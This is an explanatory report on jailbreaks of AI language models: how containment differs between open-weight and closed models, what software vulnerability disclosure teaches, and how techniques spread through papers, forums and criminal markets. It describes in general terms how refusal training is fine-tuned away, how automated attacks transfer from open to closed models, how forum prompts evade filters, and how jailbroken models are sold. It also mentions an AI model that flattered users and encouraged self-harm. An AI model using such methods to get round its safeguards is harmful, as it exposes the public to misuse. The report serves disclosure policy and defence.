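# Open-weight and closed AI models and the spread of jailbreak techniques

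## Jailbreaks, open weights and what containment means

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, add safeguards because a model that can explain chemistry or repair a program can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with an advisory panel from 30 countries and several international bodies, concluded that developers still cannot fully stop their models from producing harmful output, such as instructions for crimes.

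How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on where the model runs. A closed model runs on servers that its developer or a partner company controls, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Containment means keeping a known way past a model's safeguards from leading to harm. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can change a closed model for all users that same week, but can't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

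### What the safeguards consist of

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the company's first open-weight models since 2019. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters in a 61-gibibyte file and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Copying either model is no harder than copying any other large file.

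The weights get their values in stages. In pretraining, by far the most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training, on much less data, that changes how the model behaves. Developers use it for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Most also add adversarial training, in which they collect or invent jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. This method is weak because it needs specific examples of failure to train on, and attackers keep producing new jailbreaks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim report in the same series, described a crowd-sourced project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks. According to developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, an attacker with ten tries succeeded about half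 the time. Refusal training also changes how the model responds to requests without removing most of its dangerous knowledge.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set up the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a closed model that it released in June 2026. Anthropic tuned them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin causes needless refusals, but it also means that somebody who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most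 because a real attack tends to need several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover them all.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on explosives and other sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. A count of jailbreaks therefore depends a good deal on the counter's definition. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits jailbreaking to prompts, and researchers often call changes to the weights "tampering". The two belong together in a discussion of containment, because both result in a model that complies with harmful requests.

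### Which safeguards survive a download

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the model, the developer can do none of these things with that copy. The comparison below also includes the safeguards inside the weights.

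| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Check every request and answer | Absent, unless the person running the copy adds them |
| Monitoring | Shows the developer patterns of misuse | Shows the developer nothing |
| Account checks and bans | Keep out or expel particular users | Do not apply, since there is no account |
| Later fixes | Reach all users at once | Reach only those who choose to install them |
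| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Leaves existing copies running |
| Refusal training | Works until a jailbreak gets past it | Comes with the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Pretraining data filtering | Leaves gaps in the model's knowledge | Leaves the same gaps, which an attacker must fill |

A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, by choice or under government order, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company had no way to take back. In June 2026, according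 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a government order forced the company to disable that model for all its customers.

Monitoring a closed model can intrude on its customers' privacy. Anthropic requires Fable users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down successful ones. A developer of open weights gets no such record. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself, concede that developers in this position cannot detect abuse or trace it to a source.

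A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, though anyone with the model can easily switch the classifier off. OpenAI warned businesses building on gpt-oss that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted models. Honest firms may well add these safeguards, but an attacker will leave them out.

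The table is too stark in one respect. Many people who use open-weight models don't download them but rent access from a hosting company, or "inference provider", according to a commentary from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre. Such a company can run classifiers and close accounts much as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors. Removing a model from the main download sites also stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These obstacles mainly affect people with little determination or money, and a motivated group that kept a copy avoids them.

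Open weights also come with licences, but these may not prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, cites the alleged use of Meta's models for military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited.

Refusal training is included in the downloaded weights, but someone who has them can undo it by fine-tuning the model to comply. Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove through "unlearning", training that suppresses dangerous knowledge, but the studies collected in *Second Key Update* found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They conclude that an attacker with enough data and effort can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make the work laborious.

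Making a compromised version of a model may be onerous, but only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues observe that others can then pass it on. Later users don't have to learn a jailbreak technique, because the jailbreak is built into the file.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that all this is a poor reason to restrict open weights, because closed models share the weakness when developers sell fine-tuning as a service, as many do. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's service to weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. The result is a fair warning about fine-tuning services, but it doesn't show that open and closed models are equally hard to control. The altered GPT-3.5 still ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could inspect the training data, put a classifier in front of the model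 or end the service, but a developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy.

Pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, seems to be the most durable safeguard inside the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after pretraining did. It is unclear whether filtering works for hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

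### The technique, the model and the output

People can try to keep a jailbreak from leading to a cyberattack by limiting the technique, the model it works on or the dangerous output. Arguments about publication often fail to distinguish between these.

A jailbreak technique is knowledge, perhaps a few lines of text. A researcher can withhold it altogether or follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. Secrecy can fail if someone who knows the technique passes it on, or if someone else finds it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. Open weights probably make rediscovery more likely even for closed models, since attackers can search a downloaded model for weaknesses without being monitored and then try them on a similar closed one.

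Limiting the model means controlling who can use it and with which safeguards. Anthropic did this when it released one underlying model as both Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is open to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer and is available to a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. A published jailbreak is of little use to someone who can't access a model it works on. Developers can limit a model this way only while its weights stay on servers.

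The damage comes from a jailbroken model's output, such as working attack code, and classifiers that check answers are designed to block it directly. How much they achieve depends on the capability gain, which is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with tools already available. If a weaker, unrestricted model gives the same answer, suppressing the jailbreak technique protects nobody, however ingenious the technique is. Once an output gets out, people can share it like any other text, without access to a model.

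### Reducing harm and delaying it

Some illustrative arithmetic helps to separate two claims that people make for secrecy. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak and tells only the developer. Attackers keep looking, and they find the same technique independently at an average rate of 0.1 times a month. That rate is invented for the example; how long testers really take is a matter for measurement. If it stays constant, the chance that attackers have found the technique within *t* months is

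1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

and their average wait is 1/0.1, or ten months.

If the developer of a closed model fixes a jailbreak after one month, the chance that attackers find it before the fix is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Secrecy reduces harm in this case because, about nine times out of ten, attackers are too late and the misuse never happens.

For a downloaded copy that nobody ever fixes, the chance that attackers find the technique within 24 months is 1 − e^(−2.4), or about 91%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the researcher keeps the technique secret, the misuse still happens, but on average ten months later than if the researcher had published on the first day.

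The gap is clearer when measured by exposure, the time during which attackers hold a working technique. With immediate publication, the closed model is exposed for one month, until it is fixed. Secrecy cuts the average exposure to about a day and a half. For the downloaded copy, secrecy cuts two years of exposure to about 15 months, and ten years to about nine years and two months. It can never reduce exposure by more than ten months, however long the copies circulate.

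The result is sensitive to the rate of rediscovery:

| Finds per month | Found before a fix at one month | Found within 24 months, no fix | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 21% | 100 months |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 91% | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 39% | over 99.9% | 2 months |

At the slowest rate, a secret about an open model has a 79% chance of lasting two years. By then, attackers may have lost interest in the old model because better ones exist, so a long enough delay would in effect be a reduction. At the fastest rate, secrecy is unreliable even for a closed model that is fixed quickly.

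The arithmetic assumes that the fix arrives on the same date either way, but publication can change that date. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that publishing helps defenders by raising the alarm and bringing more people to work on a solution. If public pressure gets the fix done in one month, while a quiet report would sit in a queue for six, publication is better because it leads to one month of exposure, compared with an average of about a month and a half under secrecy.

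Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a solution exists and whether someone can impose it centrally. They compare a flaw in a website, which the owner can fix once for all users, with a flaw in master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. A jailbreak of a closed model resembles the website flaw, while a jailbreak of an open model resembles the lock flaw.

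The resemblance to a website is loose, because a fix may not cover every form of a technique. After a reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how well it blocks related techniques. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. A closed model would stay exposed to such a technique for more than one month, and the 9.5% would move towards the figures for the unrepaired copy.

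The ten-month delay can prevent some of the harm if the owners of vulnerable software use it to fix the flaws a jailbroken model would have found. Otherwise, the same harm happens later.

The model also treats attackers as one person, who either has the technique or lacks it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to a middle group, people able to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Secrecy can hold that group back long after the most skilled attackers have succeeded, provided those attackers don't share the technique. With open weights, the group may not need it. If ordinary fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, or somebody has already posted a copy without them, withholding one more prompt doesn't delay the group, and the 91% figure makes the policy look more effective than it is.

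## What software security found out about limiting publication

Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish the software flaws they find, and they have gathered data on the effects of publishing them. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse the computer running a program. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the vendor's repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public patch.

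### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In the early years, people who found a flaw usually kept quiet or told the vendor privately, and the vendor fixed it when convenient. In November 1988 a graduate student's worm, meant to be harmless, spread out of control across the internet. The US government responded by funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the centre as a broker. The centre takes in reports, works on fixes with all the affected vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No single vendor owns the finding or can suppress it indefinitely.

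Many researchers thought this process was too slow and too kind to vendors. From 1993, they could use the Bugtraq mailing list to practice full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw to everyone at once. They argued that customers could only protect themselves against flaws they knew about, and that vendors worked faster when embarrassed. The obvious objection was that attackers could also learn about flaws from the list.

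Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, giving vendors time to fix a flaw before it was published. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a default deadline of 45 days, after which it would publish the flaw whether or not a patch existed. A 90-day deadline later became a common industry standard. The deadline is as important as the head start, because a vendor that can postpone publication forever has little reason to hurry.

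Keeping each flaw secret until every user has installed the patch rarely works, though it would be safer still. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who study information systems, explain why in an article for LSE Business Review. No clear line separates people who should know from people who shouldn't, and a secret is hard to keep once anyone else has it. Patches take a long time to reach every machine, and some attackers may have found the flaw already.

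### What publication does to patches and attacks

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested the claim about embarrassed vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to model how long vendors took to release a patch. Once a flaw became public, the chance that a vendor would release its patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. This supports the use of deadlines, but a faster patch may still come too late if publication also speeds up attackers.

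*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. It compared attacks on flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws reported first to the vendor or a security company. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely and spread attacks faster and to more of the target firms. The total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

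Ransbotham and Mitra think the attacks ended sooner because publication pushed defenders to act, and attackers moved on when a method stopped working. They don't conclude that either method is better. An equal number of attacks does not mean equal harm, since an alert records an attempt but not what the attacker achieved. Early attacks presumably do more harm, because fewer firms have protected themselves by then. Full disclosure also had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage when security staff are overstretched.

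In these data, the benefit of publication depends on defenders having a countermeasure. If they cannot act on what is published, as with a jailbreak of a model that people have already downloaded, publication would make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret does little good if someone else is about to find it anyway. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often a second party finds the same flaw, and their results appear to differ widely.

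In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined 2,679 vendor records of reported flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. All the flaws were of high or critical severity, except that the OpenSSL sample also included medium ones. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties had reported it independently, which in practice meant before it became public. By that measure, 340 flaws, or 12.7%, were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records are patchy. They omit the best-known case, the Heartbleed flaw, which went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014.

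These figures correct the first version of the study, published in July 2017, which had counted some duplicates that came from a single source, such as Google's automated testing system. Removing them and adding newly accessible records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a much rarer set of data, more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 shared by a private group of exploit developers it calls BUSBY. The study checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. Others had discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the stock in a typical year, less than 1% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

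| Flaws studied | Found again within one month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| BUSBY's exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | – | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties had reported, even if one was the vendor's own security team. Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that one skilled group was keeping secret and that then turned up in public. The first kind of match is easier to get, since many people search Chrome and Android for the same rewards, often with the same tools.

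The flaws also differed. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws they could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look in different places from researchers who intend to publish. They may also search by hand, while others rely on fuzzing, or feeding a program junk data until it crashes. About 60% of BUSBY's flaws were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, whereas Herr and colleagues used open-source projects. The RAND sample is also small, with exact dates for only 127 exploits, or about nine a year.

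The annual RAND figure also understates the risk to new secrets. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits did not last much beyond 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of under 6% a year. Ablon and Bogart note that when someone else did find a flaw, it was often within the first year. A stock that mixes new exploits with old survivors will therefore have a low average rate of loss, even though the new ones are at much greater risk.

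Herr and colleagues found the same early bunching, with more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android coming within a month of the first report. This does not fit the constant rate of rediscovery assumed in the earlier arithmetic on withholding. At the first month's rate, about 36% of Android flaws would have been rediscovered within three months, compared with 20.2% in the data. Rediscovery probably slows because the easy flaws are found again quickly, leaving the hard ones. The bunching is also partly an artefact, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once its patch is public.

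Neither study measures how often a hostile party finds a flaw and tells no one, which is what someone deciding whether to keep the flaw secret would most like to know. Clary (2017) points this out about RAND's study in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses how the US government decides whether to disclose flaws or keep them for spying. He thought the low rediscovery rates RAND found weakened the case for reforming that process, but acknowledged that they don't account for theft. Theft can expose a secret flaw even if no one rediscovers it. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and one of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible.

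Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for a low overlap between the flaws that different searchers find. Flaws may be very hard to find, in which case a secret one is fairly safe. Or they may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case fixing a single flaw gives users only modest protection, because an attacker can use another. Both explanations favour keeping a flaw secret, but if flaws are plentiful, keeping any one of them secret also does little to stop attackers.

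### When export controls caught the defenders

Coordinated disclosure is a custom among researchers and vendors, but governments have also tried to limit the spread of hacking knowledge by law. A notable example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which several dozen countries agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies need an export licence. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", a category meant to cover hacking and surveillance tools.

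Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme to reward people for reporting flaws, served on the US expert group that helped renegotiate the text. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026) that the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to send the vendor code that proves it, and the vendor may be in another country. Under that wording, sending the code could look like exporting a weapon. It took the negotiators years to win exemptions for defensive activity.

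Moussouris runs a company that handles vulnerability reports, and she told this story while arguing against a newer set of controls. She says the 2013 wording threatened "catastrophic delays", but she gives no count of reports that it actually delayed. The drafting problem is still real, because an exploit is the same code whether a researcher is sending it to a vendor or a criminal is selling it. A rule that defines what is banned by its technical content will therefore cover both, unless it also depends on who is sending the code and why. A legal limit on sharing jailbreaks would have the same problem, since developers cannot fix a technique that nobody is allowed to describe to them.

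### The shrinking time between a patch and an attack

Publishing a patch for software that runs on users' own machines also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and work back from the changes. The embargo has kept the flaw secret until a fix was available, but many users have yet to install it. Coordinated disclosure relied on attackers needing some time to turn a patch into an exploit.

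Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 61 days to 28.5 in a year. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) cites a steeper fall recorded by the Zero Day Clock, a tracking project, in the mean time from discovery to exploitation, from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026.

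The two series evidently measure different things, and a few very old flaws can shift a mean a great deal. Neither series isolates AI as the cause. Rapid7's figures also stop at 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026.

According to Hive Security (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits from recent Firefox and Windows patches within hours, under constrained laboratory conditions. BUSBY's developers had needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a finished exploit. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because a patch shows where to look and a finished exploit has to work outside a laboratory. Even so, a company that installs updates a week after release can no longer assume it is safe during that week.

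These changes make long embargoes riskier too. The rediscovery rates from 2017 reflect searches by people using the tools of the time. If AI agents are now searching the same code, the rates are probably higher, and someone else is more likely to find a flaw while the vendor takes the full 90 days to write a patch.

When a developer fixes a jailbreak on its own servers, there is no gap between patch and installation because users have nothing to install. Attackers get no new file to compare with the old one, although they can still probe the changed model from outside. Faster exploit writing also makes a jailbreak more serious, because an attacker may want a jailbroken model to produce exploits from newly released software patches.

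### Whether software's rules suit jailbreaks

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, and called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security. A student who had helped replicate the model objected that software embargoes often lasted only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying release for several. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were applying conclusions from software security without checking whether the conditions behind them held for AI.

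Conditions in software are unusually favorable to publishing flaws. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find a flaw even if nobody publishes it. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. Some viruses have no vaccine, so research on how to make them helps an attacker more than a doctor. The paper's most extreme example is a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

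Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI research differs from software, mainly because so much misuse of AI exploits social habits. They cited criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which no patch can fix. Detection tools offer limited help because an attacker can train a system to evade them. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in software.

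They also rejected the common excuse that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. Researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is a good answer in a field small enough to follow a common rule, but it is weaker for jailbreaks, which hobbyists outside any research community find and post.

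A jailbreak is in some ways more like a software flaw than a faked voice, because it exploits a weakness in the developer's own product. The strength of the similarity depends on whether a fix exists, how fast the fix spreads and how long it lasts.

Experts disagree on the first point. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks, reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Moussouris describes a case that seems to support Google. In the reported bypass of Claude Fable 5, the researchers had made ordinary requests to repair faulty code, and she argues that any attempt to stop the model from answering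 such requests would make it worse at defence.

The disagreement may be largely about different kinds of jailbreak. Some techniques disguise a request in a way that honest users never would. A classifier can learn to recognise the disguise with little downside, so an embargo is clearly useful. When a harmful request looks the same as a legitimate one, the developer has to choose between leaving the gap open and refusing honest users, and the embargo will end with no fix or with one that users resent.

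Fixes to a closed model take effect faster than most software patches because users don't have to install them. This advantage shrinks when one technique works on several companies' models, since each company has to make its own fix and may not have heard about the problem. In software, CERT/CC has long coordinated such fixes across vendors. Copies of an open-weight model are harder to fix than most software, because a software patch at least reaches the users who want protection, while someone running a jailbroken copy doesn't want the fix.

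The comparison with software is weakest on the durability of fixes. A good software patch closes its flaw for everyone who installs it, but a jailbreak fix may miss variants of the technique, and there seem to be a great many variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention tests that one of them ran on four leading models, in which combining simple, published methods in different ways yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models. This looks like Ablon and Bogart's second explanation for a low overlap, that flaws are so plentiful that closing one changes little. Keeping one jailbreak secret also changes little if an attacker can build another from published methods.

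A report is most useful when it teaches the developer about a family of techniques, so the form of publication matters. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that general findings, detailed results, code and finished tools each help different people. Using a finished jailbreak may take no more skill than copying and pasting, so publishing one helps attackers who could not have devised it or worked it out from a description. A developer's engineers and other researchers can do more with a general account. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that a general account can still do harm, because it often prompts someone else to build an easy-to-use version.

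## How techniques spread through papers, forums and criminal markets

A jailbreak technique can reach a criminal through a research paper, a Reddit post, a private chat group or a paid tool. Limiting what researchers publish does not contain techniques that misusers invent and teach one another.

### From open models to closed ones

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) showed that open-weight models could help people attack closed ones. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, used a program to find attacks on small open models, whereas people had devised most earlier jailbreaks themselves. The same attacks also worked on closed models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

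The attacks succeeded much more often on OpenAI's models than on Claude, perhaps because an open model the team used to develop them had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, told WIRED he found it "extremely surprising" that the attacks transferred between models, and suggested that they do so because developers train their models on much the same text from the web.

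Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that they warned Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the week of publication. Those companies had days to respond, compared with the 45 or 90 days customary in software. The researchers then released their code and a full description of the method, but held back some of the attack texts. They reasoned that any dedicated team could have discovered the technique. Because handmade jailbreaks were already widespread, they expected publication to add little harm for the time being.

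The companies blocked the published examples, but about a week after publication Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent WIRED new ones that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands. Withholding some of the attack texts achieved little because anyone who ran the code could produce more. A longer embargo might not have helped much either, because Kolter knew of no general fix.

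It is less clear whether this kind of transfer still works. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), a podcast episode from September, features Matt Fredrikson, another of the 2023 researchers, who now runs the security company Gray Swan AI. The episode summary mentions jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". This may well refer to the 2023 work, and the summary gives no success rate for any current model. Developers have since put classifiers in front of some of their strongest models, so an attack that overcomes a model's refusals must also get past the classifiers.

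### What people shared on forums in 2023

By the time the Carnegie Mellon paper appeared, ordinary users had been posting handmade jailbreaks for more than half a year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six groups on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. About 9% of them (1,405) were jailbreaks.

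Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active of these refined and shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord groups and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording, which they call "communities". Over 90% of the families had fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, these small families involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The difference probably reflects how well the prompts worked, since people copy and adapt jailbreaks that succeed.

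A family of jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, for fear of detection. A company that watched only public sites would have learned of the technique more than three months after it appeared.

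The team also tested the jailbreaks on six models, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They repeated the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of questions that each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Smaller families, average | Best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% | 100% |
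| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% | 87% |

The first column is high because the prohibited categories included legal advice and political campaigning, which the model often helped with anyway. For questions about illegal activity, the March version answered 5% without a jailbreak and 52% with an average one. The test counted specific answers but did not establish whether they gave the user more than a search engine would, so it provides little evidence about capability gain.

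Publicity alone did not get these jailbreaks fixed quickly. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. They worked almost as well in June as in March, although OpenAI could have read them on Reddit. This is much slower than the one-month fix in the earlier calculation about secrecy.

By November OpenAI had evidently added a safeguard, since 71% of the prompts tested from the large families now worked less than a tenth of the time. The new version refused even a simple sum if a known jailbreak came with it, which suggests that the safeguard recognised familiar wording. Small changes to that wording raised the success rate of the best prompts in the large families from 48% to as much as 86%. As with the Carnegie Mellon attacks, the developer had blocked the circulating texts more successfully than the technique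 behind them.

Many of the jailbreaks also worked on models they weren't written for. The best ones for ChatGPT succeeded 91% of the time on Google's closed PaLM 2 and 97% of the time on ChatGLM, an open model. A technique can therefore move between companies' products without anyone running a program on downloaded weights.

*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, covers more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums. More than 77% of them were about getting around the restrictions on public models. Before 2025, AI-powered attacks came up only in isolated posts, but at least seven criminal forums now have threads on them. Discussion jumped between December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the release of Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

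These figures can't extend the 2023 series, because Shen and colleagues counted jailbreaks, whereas BI.ZONE counted posts, including those that only asked whether a technique works. The timing of the jump suggests that people start searching again when a new model comes out, as one would expect if old techniques stop working or people doubt that they still do.

### What sellers offer

Some people also sell jailbreaks, or say they do. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a bulletin from a threat intelligence company, describes offers and boasts that its researchers had seen by 16 June. Someone on a Telegram channel claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but gave no prices. A user of Exploit, a criminal forum, wrote that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply.

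ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. But on 10 June, a Russian-speaking user of another forum, ReHub, claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The user shared a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and an explanation.

None of this establishes that the jailbreaks worked. ZeroFox warns that it cannot always verify its information. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and a buyer who has paid for a useless prompt is unlikely to complain to the authorities. Even if the ReHub claim was true, bypassing the system prompt would not necessarily defeat Fable 5's separate classifiers. The bulletin is better evidence of demand for jailbreaks and of how quickly people start work on a new model.

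A Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim turned a forum tutorial into a product, according to research by the security company Cato Networks, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted the tutorial on a Russian-language forum, describing six ways around the safety filters of Claude Opus. By 21 June, Trim was selling the same audience an attack tool with those jailbreaks built in.

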